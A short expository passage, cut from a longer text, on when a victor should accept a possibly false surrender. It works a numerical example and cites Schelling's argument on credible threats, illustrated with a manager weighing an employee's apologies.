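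Even that limit is too strict if a cornered opponent fights harder. Suppose desperation doubles the winner's losses from fighting on, from 3 to 6, without changing its 90% chance of winning. Fighting on is then worth only 3, compared with an expected 2 from accepting a false submission. The winner should therefore accept even a submission that is probably false, unless the chance that it is false exceeds 87.5%.

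A victor who refuses ever to trust a deceiver's submission again can also weaken his own threats. As Thomas Schelling argued in *Arms and Influence* (1966), a threat gives people a reason to stop only if they believe that stopping will spare them. An employee who knows that her manager will treat every future apology as a lie gains nothing by dropping her complaint. He would do better to tell her what she must hand over, and how long she must keep her word, before he will believe her again.
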